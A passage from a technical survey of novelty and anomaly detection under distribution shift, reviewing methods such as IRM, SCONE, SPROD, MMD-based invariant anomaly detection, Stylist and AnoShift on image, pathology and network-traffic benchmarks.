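| Platypus (novel) | yes | no |

The bill predicts the label perfectly in every environment. Wings add no further information, since all the training animals have them. A representation that keeps only the bill therefore meets the IRM constraint with the lowest possible risk. A representation that keeps both features does too, but IRM does not favour the one that keeps both. The information bottleneck version of IRM would discard the wings. Without wings, the platypus and the duck have identical features, so no score computed from those features can separate them.

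Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, study this problem in classifiers trained on images from a single domain, such as microscope slides. They divide the input into class features and independent domain features. They prove that if training keeps everything needed to predict the label and otherwise compresses the input as much as possible, the representation retains no information about the domain features.

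Ordinary training has no explicit compression term, so this describes a tendency at most. Mutual information is also a poor guide to what a network can detect, because a feature that never varies in training, such as wings, has zero mutual information with every representation, including one that preserves it.

The experiments are more convincing. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on images of colon tissue, leaving out a third of the classes. With the confidence score, it accepted 59% of the images from the missing classes. It also accepted 38% of handwritten digits and 96% of texture photographs, which look nothing like tissue. Nearest-neighbour distances in DINOv2, a network pretrained on a wide variety of images, detected essentially all the digits and textures but accepted 67% of the images from the missing classes.

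The proposed solution first uses DINOv2 to reject images that are further from the training set than 99% of the training images are. The fine-tuned network then checks the rest. The table gives FPR95 averaged over ten datasets, and all results use nearest-neighbour distances.

| Detector | New classes, same domain | Images from other domains |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 alone | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 64.4 | 25.8 |
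| Both in sequence | 64.3 | 2.5 |

The first stage removes the absurd errors, except on an eleventh dataset, of rocks. Outliers in that dataset, such as a marble countertop, made its threshold so loose that the combined detector still accepted 52.5% of images from other domains. New classes from the same domain are as hard to detect as they were without the first stage.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) connects the loss to neural collapse, a pattern in which all the training images of a class end up with nearly the same features. In the extreme case, the features of $K$ classes vary in only $K-1$ directions. A network with two classes and 512 features would then use one direction and lose any sign of novelty in the other 511.

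### Accepting shifted inputs while rejecting new classes

Removing background information could thus help or hurt a detector, and testing only one ability can hide damage to the other. Yang and colleagues designed a detection score, SEM, for the full-spectrum task they proposed in 2022. It combines a measure based on high-level features, which mix content and style, with one based on low-level image statistics, which capture only style. The combination is meant to cancel out the style. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a shared benchmark, includes the same task, in which a detector should accept a blurred image of a dog if dogs are a known class.

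Existing detectors tend to be better at flagging known classes in changed styles, such as artistic renditions, than at flagging new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found this pattern in modern detectors when it compared the two kinds of image at similar visual distances from the training images.

Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, train one network for both tasks, using an unlabelled mixture of ordinary inputs, shifted inputs from known classes and inputs from new classes, collected while the system is in use. An earlier method, WOODS, trains the network to reject as much of the mixture as possible while still accepting and correctly classifying nearly all the labelled images. This also pushes it to reject shifted images of known classes.

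The new method, SCONE, adds a margin to the energy threshold. The network rejects an input when its energy, $E(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, is above zero, but training requires nearly all labelled images to have an energy below some negative number $\eta$. If shifted images have features close to those of the labelled ones, the network should accept them too.

The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The shifted images had added noise, and the novel ones showed street numbers. All the methods in the table use the energy to detect novel images.

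| Method | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.1 | 35.6 |
| IRM | 77.9 | 63.7 |
| REx | 76.9 | 55.9 |
| WOODS | 52.8 | 2.1 |
| SCONE, $\eta = -2$ | 58.5 | 3.2 |
| SCONE, $\eta = -10$ | 84.7 | 10.9 |
| SCONE, $\eta = -20$ | 84.6 | 19.0 |

IRM and REx classified noisy images slightly better than ERM but were much worse at detecting novelty. SCONE with a margin of −10 beat ERM on both measures, although a larger margin only made detection worse. On a larger test with ImageNet photographs, SCONE classified 65.3% of noisy images correctly, compared with 44.5% for WOODS, but its false positive rate was also higher, at 27.1% compared with 10.5%.

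SCONE has an important advantage over ERM and IRM because its unlabelled data contain the same kinds of noise and novel images as the test data. When Bai and colleagues left the noisy images out of the unlabelled data, SCONE's accuracy on noisy test images was 76.5%, hardly better than ERM's.

They also prove, for two classes, that a large enough margin guarantees correct classification of any shifted input whose features are close enough to those of a labelled input. Their theorem also covers the detector's acceptance of such inputs, but this part is trivial. The proof sets the two logits to $g/2$ and $-g/2$, so the energy is never above $-\log 2$ and the detector accepts every input.

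### Pretrained features and vision-language models

The best recent results on Waterbirds come from networks not trained on it. In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) compared 12 detectors on five datasets with misleading cues, using a frozen ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, scoring images by their distance to the nearest training images gave an AUROC of 98.6%, compared with 62.3% for confidence. Fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially for feature-based scores.

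Their own method, SPROD, represents each class by several average feature vectors, called prototypes:

1. Average the features of each class and assign every training image to the nearest average.
2. Within each class, compute separate averages for the correctly assigned images and for those assigned to each wrong class. The mistakes are probably birds on the unusual background.
3. Move each image to the nearest of its own class's averages and recompute them.

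SPROD scores a new input by its closeness to the nearest prototype. It averaged 85.0% AUROC over the five datasets, compared with 80.3% for the nearest-neighbour method. SPROD scored 98.8% on Waterbirds but only 61.6% on CelebA, where it accepted 94% of the bald men as familiar. Waterbirds may be unusually easy for frozen features, since its birds are pasted onto the backgrounds and a detector could pick up traces of the editing.

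Vision-language models such as CLIP can detect novelty without any training on the task. The standard method, maximum concept matching (MCM), compares an image with a phrase such as "a photo of a waterbird" for each known class, turns the similarities into probabilities and uses the largest as the score. According to Zohrabi and colleagues, MCM reaches 98.4% AUROC on Waterbirds, and SPROD with CLIP's image features reaches 99.0%. MCM doesn't use the misleading training set, so this result doesn't show that it would resist a spurious correlation learned in training.

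In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) find that the image encoders of CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2 are still vulnerable to correlations between objects and backgrounds. Because these encoders represent a scene roughly as the sum of a foreground part and a background part, Zaazou and Thomas could use synthetic images to learn a representation that ignores the background. It gave a worst-group accuracy above 90% on Waterbirds even when every training bird was on its usual background. This result is for classification, and it may not carry over to novelty detection, as the platypus example shows. *SpurLens* (2025) found that language models that accept images also did worse on Waterbirds when the background was misleading, though the artificial look of the pictures may be partly responsible.

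Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *ΔEnergy*, treating 40% of the ImageNet classes as known and the rest as new. MCM had an AUROC of 85.8% when the known classes appeared in ordinary photographs, but this fell to 75.7% when they appeared as sketches, artistic renditions and other shifted images.

Their score measures how much the energy changes when one resets an image's highest similarities to zero. They reset the top two, one at a time, and average the changes. At the temperature they use, this is almost exactly

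$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log(1-p_1) + \log(1-p_2)\big]$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest class probabilities. An image split evenly between two breeds of dog scores 0.69. One with a largest probability of 50% and a second of 5% scores 0.37, although MCM would rate both images at 0.5. The new score therefore tolerates confusion between two known classes, which is common for shifted images. It achieved 87.1% on ordinary photographs and 78.7% on shifted ones.

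Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned the text prompts with 16 images per class, adding a term that encourages a large energy change for known classes. The table compares this with three other ways of adapting CLIP. The last two columns show how well each method separates shifted images of known classes from images of new classes.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, shifted images | AUROC | FPR95 |
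|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 82.1 | 61.4 | 72.9 | 73.2 |
| GalLoP | 84.5 | 61.8 | 57.0 | 91.2 |
| CRoFT | 82.0 | 62.8 | 76.3 | 69.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 81.5 | 63.3 | 81.9 | 65.9 |

GalLoP was the most accurate on ordinary images and by far the worst detector, although its developers designed it for both classification and detection. *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports a similar problem with earlier prompt-tuned detectors, whose performance dropped significantly when known objects appeared in unseen styles. It links part of the drop to the model forgetting what it learned in pretraining. At the threshold that accepted 95% of the shifted images from known classes, even the best method in the table also accepted about two thirds of the images from new classes.

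## Anomaly detectors trained across several environments

The detectors in the previous section could use the labels or names of several known classes, but a factory that inspects machine parts or a laboratory that screens tissue may have only normal examples to train on. Researchers usually call this version of novelty detection "anomaly detection". IRM cannot guide the choice of representation here, because every training label is "normal" and a classifier that always answers "normal" is therefore optimal in every environment, whatever the representation.

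In *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that anomaly detectors are especially prone to shortcuts, because anything the normal examples share can look like part of being normal. If most of a bank's transactions take place in business hours, a detector may miss a fraud at noon and flag an honest customer who is active at night. Their remedy constrains only the features, requiring those of normal examples to have the same distribution in every environment.

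### From a causal graph to a penalty

Carvalho and colleagues divide an input into content, which determines whether it is an anomaly, and style. Let $W$ be 0 for a normal input and 1 for an anomaly, let $E$ be the environment, and let $Z = \Phi(X)$ be the representation. Their causal graph makes these assumptions:

- $W$ affects the content and may also affect the style.
- $E$ affects the style but not the content.
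- A hidden factor may affect both $W$ and $E$, for example if one hospital treats more cancer patients than another.

A representation that ignores style depends on content alone. The only remaining link between $Z$ and $E$ then runs through the hidden factor and $W$, and knowing $W$ blocks it:

$$Z \perp E \mid W$$

Without a hidden factor, $Z$ is independent of $E$ even if $W$ is unknown. The training data contain only cases with $W = 0$, so the part of the condition that a learner can enforce is that normal examples from any two environments have the same feature distribution. The penalty adds up the differences over all pairs of environments:

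$$\Omega = \sum_{e \neq e'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(Z \mid W=0, E=e),\ P(Z \mid W=0, E=e')\big)$$

MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy. For distributions $P$ and $Q$, its square is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(u,u')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,u)]$$

where $z$ and $z'$ come from $P$, $u$ and $u'$ come from $Q$, and $k$ measures similarity on a scale from 1 for identical points down to 0 for distant ones. The result is large if points are more similar within environments than between them. With a Gaussian $k$, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

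Training adds $\Omega$ to the detector's usual loss, which has to make the encoder preserve information about the input. Carvalho and colleagues illustrate this with points that have three coordinates. A point is normal if its first two coordinates are equal, and the third is the environment. The encoder should keep only the first two. If it keeps only the first, it is invariant but can't distinguish the normal point (1, 1, 1) from the anomaly (1, 2, 1). If it keeps all three, it can distinguish them but also reacts to the environment.

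Carvalho and colleagues call the invariance "partial" because the penalty matches normal examples only. They conjecture that this is enough if $W$ does not affect the style, as when a digit's background colour is unrelated to which digit it is. Tissue may not meet this condition. Suppose one hospital's stain darkened tumour cells more than another's but left healthy cells the same. A feature that measured darkness would incur no penalty, even though its values for tumours would differ between the hospitals.

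### Six detectors on tissue from five hospitals

The main test uses Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node slides from five Dutch hospitals. *A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding* (2025) reports that the benchmark version has about 450,000 small patches from 50 slides, ten per hospital. A patch counts as tumour if its central region contains any tumour tissue. The hospitals differ in staining, imaging and patients, although three used the same scanner, according to *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?* (2024).

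Carvalho and colleagues trained on about 50,000 normal patches from each of two or three hospitals and tested on the others. They added the penalty to six detectors:

- **STFPM** trains a student network to copy a pretrained teacher's features on normal images, and scores a new image by how much the two disagree.
- **Reverse distillation** trains a student to reconstruct the teacher's features from a compressed code.
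- **CFA** adapts pretrained features so that normal ones gather around stored reference points.
- **MeanShift** fine-tunes a pretrained network using angles measured from the average normal image.
- **CSI** trains from scratch, with rotated or rearranged images as stand-ins for anomalies.
- **Red PANDA** uses labels for a nuisance factor to remove it from the features.

The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over the unseen hospitals, without and with the penalty.

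| Detector | Two training hospitals | Three training hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| STFPM | 77.1 / 79.5 | 75.3 / 77.1 |
| Reverse distillation | 74.5 / 77.3 | 70.9 / 71.5 |
| CFA | 53.7 / 55.5 | 60.1 / 60.3 |
| MeanShift | 71.2 / 77.3 | 71.5 / 73.9 |
| CSI | 53.5 / 60.1 | 55.6 / 61.8 |
| Red PANDA | 65.4 / 73.8 | 69.6 / 76.1 |

Every average rose, but some gains are smaller than the variation between runs, typically one or two points. For individual hospitals, the change ranged from a loss of half a point to a gain of 11 points. Red PANDA gained the most, although it already uses environment labels. The two-hospital figures need some caution because the paper also prints them as the results of a digit experiment. They probably belong to Camelyon17, since they include results for CFA, which Carvalho and colleagues could not get to work on the digits.

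Adding a third training hospital did not always help. On the two hospitals unseen in both experiments, MeanShift with the penalty averaged 77.1% after training on two hospitals and 73.9% after training on three, assuming both tables number the hospitals the same way.

The gains were more consistent on Waterbirds, where one kind of bird was normal and the other was the anomaly. About 95% of the training photographs had a land background, while the test photographs had a water background. The penalty raised AUROC by 3 to 11 points for all six detectors. On clothing images with up to four changes of style, the penalty also helped after the largest shift, but three of the five detectors lost one or two points on images in the familiar style.

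The penalty's weight also matters, because too large a weight erases the differences between normal and abnormal inputs. The best weight on Camelyon17 ranged from 1 to 100 depending on the detector. Carvalho and colleagues suggest a simple search, but measuring AUROC during the search requires labelled anomalies, which an anomaly detector is meant to work without.

These AUROC scores also compare normal and tumour patches from the same hospital. If a new hospital's equipment raised every anomaly score by the same amount, AUROC would not change, but a fixed threshold could flag every patch. Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) address this problem for unusual machine sounds in *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization*. They rescale each anomaly score by how densely the reference recordings are packed nearby, so that one threshold can serve several environments.

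### When normal content differs between hospitals

The derivation assumes that the environment has no effect on normal content. Carvalho and colleagues mention that patients differ between hospitals in age and other illnesses, and healthy tissue may vary with both. With only ten slides per hospital, chance differences between slides could also change the mix of normal content.

A difference in the proportion of tumours is less of a problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that mainly performs preventive examinations, so most of its images show healthy tissue. The penalty handles this case because it compares only normal patches.

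Suppose that normal patches are either dense or fatty, and that 80% are dense in hospital A but only 50% in hospital B. A feature that is 1 for dense tissue and 0 for fatty tissue describes content perfectly, but its squared MMD between the hospitals is $2(0.8-0.5)^2(1-k)$, where $k$ is the similarity between the values 0 and 1. With $k = 0.61$ this is 0.07, whereas a feature that does not distinguish the two types has no penalty. The penalty therefore favours merging the types, which may remove evidence that the detector needs to recognise a tumour.

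Matching distributions can also fail to penalise a feature that should be rejected. Suppose that in both hospitals half the patches are dense tissue and half are fatty. A feature that is 1 for dense tissue in A and 1 for fatty tissue in B then has the same distribution in each, so its penalty is zero even though it indicates opposite tissue types in the two hospitals.

A conditional version would compare like with like. If $C$ is the type of normal content, it would require

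$$Z \perp E \mid W = 0,\ C$$

and add up the MMD separately for each type. This would accept the good feature in the first example and penalise the bad one in the second. It requires a label for the type of every training image, and each type has to occur in at least two environments. If labels are available, one could also resample the images so that every hospital has the same mix, which fixes the first problem but not the second.

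### Contrastive pairs from different cameras

Another approach pairs individual images instead of matching whole distributions. Contrastive training teaches a network to give similar features to certain pairs of images and different features to the rest. Normally a pair consists of two altered copies of one image. Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues (2022), in *Env-Aware Anomaly Detection*, take the second image from another environment, so that the network learns to ignore differences in style. Their method, EA-MoCo, works as follows:

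1. Train an autoencoder on all the training images and use its codes to measure how similar two images are.
2. For each image, choose another environment at random and find the most similar image in it.
3. Train a network to give these two images similar features, and to separate them from the other images in the batch.
4. Fit an ordinary anomaly detector to the resulting features.

They tested it on iWildCam, a set of camera-trap images in which each camera is an environment. They treated some species as normal and others as anomalies, and all the test images came from new cameras. For comparison, they trained networks to separate two groups of normal species, using ERM, IRM and LISA (a data augmentation method). The table gives the average AUROC of eight detectors.

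| Training method for the features | Needs class labels | Needs environment labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | yes | no | 63.0 |
| IRM | yes | yes | 66.8 |
| LISA | yes | yes | 71.1 |
| MoCo v3 (ordinary contrastive training) | no | no | 70.4 |
| EA-MoCo | no | yes | 71.7 |

Most of the 8.7-point gain over ERM that Smeu and colleagues emphasise comes from contrastive training itself. The environment labels added 1.3 points. EA-MoCo beat MoCo v3 with six of the eight detectors, but MoCo v3 with a nearest-neighbour detector scored highest, at 78.9%.

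The pairing step may limit the gain. Two night-time pictures can look alike overall even if they show different species, and training on such a pair would teach the network to ignore content.

When Carvalho and colleagues tested detectors on images of handwritten digits and clothing, every detector also did much worse with features trained with IRM or LISA than with ordinary pretrained features.

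### Dropping the most variable features

The same group later proposed a method that requires no further training of the network. *Stylist*, which Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking*, starts with the features of a pretrained network and scores feature $i$ by

$$\text{score}_i = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \neq b}\ \mathcal{W}\big(P(f_i \mid E=a),\ P(f_i \mid E=b)\big)$$

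where $\mathcal{W}$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one has to move the values of one distribution to turn it into the other. Stylist drops the features with the highest scores and gives the rest to an ordinary detector.

For two samples of equal size, $\mathcal{W}$ is the average gap between their sorted values. The example below has three features and three environments with three images each.

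| Feature | Values in A | Values in B | Values in C | Distances A–B, A–C, B–C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 2, 5, 8 | 0, 5, 10 | 1.33, 2.67, 1.33 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 | 3, 6, 3 | 4 |

Stylist would drop feature 3 first, then feature 2, whose average is constant but whose spread changes. The score depends on each feature's units, so multiplying a feature by ten would multiply its score by ten. Stylist also scores each feature separately, so it misses changes in how features vary together, which MMD can detect.

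To check the ranking, Smeu and colleagues extracted features from objects and backgrounds separately and combined them. The top 40% of the ranked features all came from backgrounds. In an earlier version, *Environment-biased Feature Ranking for Novelty Detection Robustness* (2023), the top 15% of features predicted the environment almost as well as the full set, while about 50% were needed when features were chosen at random.

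The effect of feature selection on detection depends on the dataset. In fMoW, the training data are satellite images from four regions and the test images are from Australia. In DomainNet, the training images are in styles such as paintings and photographs, and the test images are sketches. COCOShift95 consists of objects pasted onto landscapes, with a strong artificial correlation between object and landscape. The table gives the AUROC of a nearest-neighbour detector with all features, then with the best selection of features.

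| Pretrained network | fMoW | DomainNet | COCOShift95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 59.0 / 60.3 | 50.6 / 50.8 | 79.8 / 85.1 |
| CLIP | 54.3 / 55.5 | 60.8 / 61.5 | 94.5 / 94.9 |
| BLIP-2 | 58.6 / 59.1 | 65.1 / 65.8 | 96.7 / 96.8 |

The gains are small for the vision-language models CLIP and BLIP-2. The options include keeping every feature, so the best selection can't score below the baseline. The paper's largest gain was eight points on fMoW, where a different nearest-neighbour detector's score rose from 41.9% to 49.9%, which is no better than guessing.

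Stylist also assumes that style changes more than content between environments. If hospitals treat different mixes of patients, Stylist may drop a useful content feature, just as the MMD penalty may suppress one. When Smeu and colleagues resampled their datasets to equalise the mix of classes, AUROC stayed the same or rose by up to 0.87 points, so differences in class mix did little harm in their tests.

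### Successors without environment labels

Two methods from 2025 don't need environment labels. *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) describes one that creates artificial anomalies by distorting the part of each normal image that most influences a pretrained network and leaving the rest unchanged. The background is then the same in both images, so the detector can't use it to tell them apart. The detector also trains on images with altered colours that keep their original labels.

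On Camelyon17, with three training hospitals, this method scored 75.0% on familiar hospitals and 72.4% on new ones. Red PANDA, with environment labels, scored 68.0% and 65.9%. These figures are hard to compare with those of Carvalho and colleagues, because reverse distillation scored 56.3% on new hospitals in this study and 70.9% in theirs, a larger gap than any gain from the penalty.

The method in *Subject Information Extraction for Novelty Detection with Domain Shifts* (Qu, Fu and Fan, 2025) needs only the number of backgrounds in the training set. Its network splits each image into a subject code and a background code and makes the two as independent as possible. To stop the codes from swapping roles, it fits the background code with one cluster per background. With nine normal digits on three backgrounds, a three-cluster code should capture the background. If there were also three digits,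 the cluster count would not distinguish digit from background.

On Kurcuma, a set of kitchen utensils in seven styles, this method averaged 70.0% AUROC. IRM features with a density-based score reached only 49.6%.

### Current pretrained features

Large pretrained networks still encode the source of an image. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten networks trained on tissue images. Among each image's 50 nearest neighbours, they divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same medical centre. Only Virchow2 had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. A simple classifier could identify the medical centre from another network's features with 99.3% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later comparison of 20 networks in which correcting both the stain colours and the features did not eliminate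 the loss of accuracy between centres.

But features that encode the environment may still separate normal from abnormal. In *Renormaly*, Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) argue that the main problem in industrial inspection is an outdated reference. After the lighting changes, even an image of a normal part is far from all the normal images a nearest-neighbour detector has stored. Cao and colleagues added 16 normal images from the new setting to the stored ones and left the network unchanged. The table shows how much of the lost AUROC this recovered on RobustAD, a set of industrial images taken under changed conditions. It covers only the conditions in which the detector had lost at least five points of AUROC.

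| Network | Average loss, in points | Median share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 19.9 | 95% |
| DINOv2 | 39.8 | 93% |
| CLIP | 45.2 | 99% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 93% |

Most of the information needed to detect defects was therefore still in the features. Cao and colleagues prove that a shift destroys no information if it transforms the features of every image in the same reversible way. A shift can destroy information if its effect varies from image to image in the direction that separates defects from normal parts.

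ADShift and FiCo, which try to learn invariant features from altered training images, had little advantage on RobustAD over a simple method that stores normal features. Without images from the new setting, they scored 71.3% and 68.9%, compared with 70.8% for the simple method. With four normal images from that setting, all three scored between 84% and 87%.

Four verified normal images are easy to obtain in many factories, but a detector may have to work before anyone has verified any. To handle this, Cao and colleagues change the brightness, colour and background of the training images and record the directions in which the features move. If a test image deviates unusually far in these directions across most of its area, their method reduces the deviation to the level of normal training images. A small defect affects only a few patches, so it should remain visible. The method scored 85.4%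 on RobustAD without new images, but the same detector scored 83.0% without the correction, so much of the lead over ADShift comes from a better base detector. Removing the directions from the features completely gave only 83.6%, probably because they also carry information about defects.

In *ShiftSplit-AD*, Muhamath (2026) found larger drops in performance when filtering DINOv2 features. The method removes patterns that many patches of an image share and scores what remains. It raised AUROC from 67.8% to 72.9% on photographs of aircraft engine blades under changed conditions, but lowered it from 88.9% to 78.0% for one type of damage. On four kinds of objects and materials photographed under unchanged conditions, average AUROC fell from 98.9% to 91.3%.

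## Network traffic over ten years and the difference between drift and novelty

Drift is distribution shift that happens over time. It can occur in a single place, unlike the shift between separate hospitals or cameras. In a computer network, for example, people adopt new programs, administrators update servers and attackers change their methods. Drift makes novelty detection harder because harmless changes in normal traffic and new kinds of attack both look unlike past traffic. Smeu and colleagues consider the combination of nuisance shift and content shift the most realistic case, and say that anomaly detection research has mostly neglected it.

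### Ten years of traffic at Kyoto University

*AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from records of network traffic at Kyoto University between November 2006 and December 2015. Most of the traffic comes from 348 honeypots, which are machines meant to attract attackers. Honeypots never request connections, so nearly everything that reaches them counts as an attack. The normal traffic comes from a separate server that handled mail and domain names (DNS). Attacks make up 89.5% of the records. Each record describes one connection by 14 features, such as its duration, the type of service and the number of bytes sent.

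The detectors train on normal traffic from 2006 to 2010. There are three test sets: other records from those years, a near set from 2011 to 2013, and a far set from 2014 and 2015. Dragoi and colleagues tested eleven detectors, including these:

- **Deep SVDD** maps normal records close to a single point and scores new ones by their distance from it.
- **Local outlier factor** checks whether a record lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do.
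- **Isolation forest** counts how many random splits it takes to separate a record from the rest.
- **COPOD** measures how extreme a record's values are.
- **The autoencoder** scores a record by how badly it reconstructs it.
- **The masked model**, a small version of the language model BERT, hides some of a record's features and predicts them from the others.

The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
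|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 92.7 | 87.0 | 34.5 |
| Local outlier factor | 91.5 | 79.3 | 35.0 |
| Isolation forest | 86.1 | 75.3 | 27.2 |
| COPOD | 85.6 | 54.2 | 50.4 |
| Masked model | 84.5 | 86.1 | 28.2 |
| Autoencoder | 81.0 | 44.1 | 20.0 |

On the far set, COPOD scored highest of the eleven detectors but did no better than guessing. Most of the others did much worse. Given a normal connection and an attack, the autoencoder rated the normal connection as more anomalous in four out of five pairs. Labels for past attacks did not help much either. XGBoost, a standard classifier trained on both normal traffic and attacks, fell from 99.8% to 38.7%.

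Part of the decline up to 2013 came from how Dragoi and colleagues prepared the data. They sorted three numerical features into bins to suit the masked model. Without the bins, the autoencoder scored 86.8% on the near set instead of 44.1%, but still only 30.8% on the far set.

The masked model's score also fell suddenly, from 82.3% on 2013 to 22.1% on 2014, then rose to 36.9% on 2015, so its performance did not simply fall with distance in time. Dragoi and colleagues suggest that one cause was the rise in DNS traffic from 4% of the total in 2013 to 37% in 2014. They also found that attacks in the far years resembled normal traffic from the training years, while normal traffic in the far years was very different from it.

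In *Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection via Batch Normalization*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023) blame attackers who imitate normal traffic. They may be partly right, but all the normal traffic came from one server, so a change in how people used that server could have had a large effect. In *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*, Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025) note that the creators of the Kyoto data do not explain its shifts.

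### What retraining recovered

Dragoi and colleagues compared three ways of training the masked model on several years of data. Pooled training mixes all the years, and fine-tuning keeps training the same model from one year to the next. In distillation, a new model learns from each year's data while matching the predictions of the previous year's model. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Training method | Trained on 2006–2007, average for 2011–2015 | Trained on 2006–2010, average for 2011–2015 | Trained on 2006–2010, score for 2014 |
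|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 71.3 | 62.7 | 21.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 73.0 | 62.7 | 20.6 |
| Distillation | 75.4 | 66.1 | 23.1 |

Distillation gained about three points over the other methods when all five years were available, but it did not solve the problem in 2014. The table also shows that adding the data from 2008 to 2010 lowered the average by about nine or ten points with every method, a larger effect that Dragoi and colleagues do not emphasise. If drift were steady, more recent data should have helped. The average may have fallen because the extra years broadened what the model classified as normal traffic until it included later attacks.

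None of these models was fitted to any data from the test years. Li and colleagues instead let the detector adapt to each new batch of traffic. It rescales the batch to mean zero and variance one, then scores each record by its distance from the centre. Training treats each year as a separate distribution and mixes in records from other years as artificial anomalies, so that the detector learns features that suit this procedure. One version scored about 62% on 2014 and 2015, where no other method reached 50%.

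Li and colleagues used batches in which only 1% to 20% of the records were attacks, although attacks make up most of the original data. Their method needs most of the records in each batch to be normal. If an attack fills most of a batch, the detector will use the attack as its baseline for normal traffic.

Mousavipour and colleagues trained a model on data from 2007, adapted it with data from 2011, and tested it on data from 2011 to 2014. Their system checks for a change in the distribution of its own scores, selects records that account for the change, and updates itself by a form of distillation. Across three datasets, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was up to 11.72% higher than that of OWAD, an earlier method. But OWAD trains only on normal traffic, while the new system starts with labelled attacks. In one of the other datasets, 98% of the normal records were synthetic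 after balancing.

The system also labels the new data itself, so it could mislabel an attack as normal and then learn from that error. *METANOIA* (2025) similarly warns that simply adding incremental learning to an intrusion detector makes it worse at detecting intrusions.

A good AUROC does not guarantee useful alarms either. *RankShift* (2026) describes a detector set up on normal records from the first half of a system log and tested on the second half. On the Thunderbird log, its AUROC was 98.3%, but it detected only 21.3% of the anomalies at an alert level of 5%.

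### An alarm for broken relations

Adapting to new traffic does not tell a detector which changes are harmless. Invariance suggests a way to separate them:

1. Divide past normal traffic into periods and treat each period as an environment.
2. Look for relations between features that were the same in every period, using tests like those in invariant causal prediction.
3. Keep the relations that held while the features themselves changed.
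4. Raise an alarm when new traffic breaks one of these relations, and ignore changes that leave them all intact.

*Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (2019) applies tests like those in the second step to data that change over time. The full procedure is an inference from the work on invariance, and the AnoShift experiments did not test it.

Suppose a server receives $x$ requests a minute and sends $y$ replies. In three past years, $x$ averaged 100, 150 and 200. Each year, $y$ equalled $0.9x$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. The number of requests drifts, but its relation to the number of replies is stable. The table compares two new observations, one from ordinary growth and one from an attack that sends requests the server cannot answer.

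| New traffic | Requests | Replies | Distance from nearest yearly average | Replies minus $0.9x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 300 | 271 | 135 | +1 |
| Attack | 200 | 120 | 52 | −60 |

A detector that measures distance from the past rates the growth as much more anomalous than the attack, the same kind of reversal as in AnoShift. A detector that measures deviation from the stable relation gets this right, because the attack is 20 standard deviations away from the relation and the growth is well within the noise. The feature ranking in the previous section would miss this relation, because both features drift.

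If the noise is Gaussian, an alarm threshold of four standard deviations, or 12 replies, would cause a false alarm about once every 16,000 minutes, or 11 days. A system that monitored 100 such relations would have about nine false alarms a day, even if none of the relations changed.

### Why stable relations may mislead

A relation that held in the past can break for a harmless reason. If a software update made the server combine some replies, the server might send 120 replies to 200 requests, the same numbers as in the attack. No detector that uses only these two numbers could tell the cases apart. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) describes this as a practical problem, since even subtle changes in harmless traffic can alter the relations between features and sharply increase false alarms.

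*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) distinguishes a change in how often familiar behaviours occur from a change in the behaviours themselves. The proposed alarm can stay silent for the first kind of change, as it does when the number of requests grows. When the behaviours themselves change, someone still has to check whether the change is harmful.

Ignoring drift makes some attacks harder to detect, because an attack can also leave every stable relation intact. A thief might copy data through valid requests that the server answers as usual. If this raised the traffic to 300 requests and 271 replies, a distance-based detector would flag it, but the alarm would treat it as ordinary growth.

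Using periods as environments can also make a system discard genuinely new patterns as non-invariant, and Lopez-Paz warns against using time slices in continual learning for this reason. Suppose the server's owner installed a security service last year that logs every request. The match between requests and log entries did not exist in earlier years, so the procedure would drop it. An attack that bypassed the log would then go unnoticed unless it also broke an older relation.

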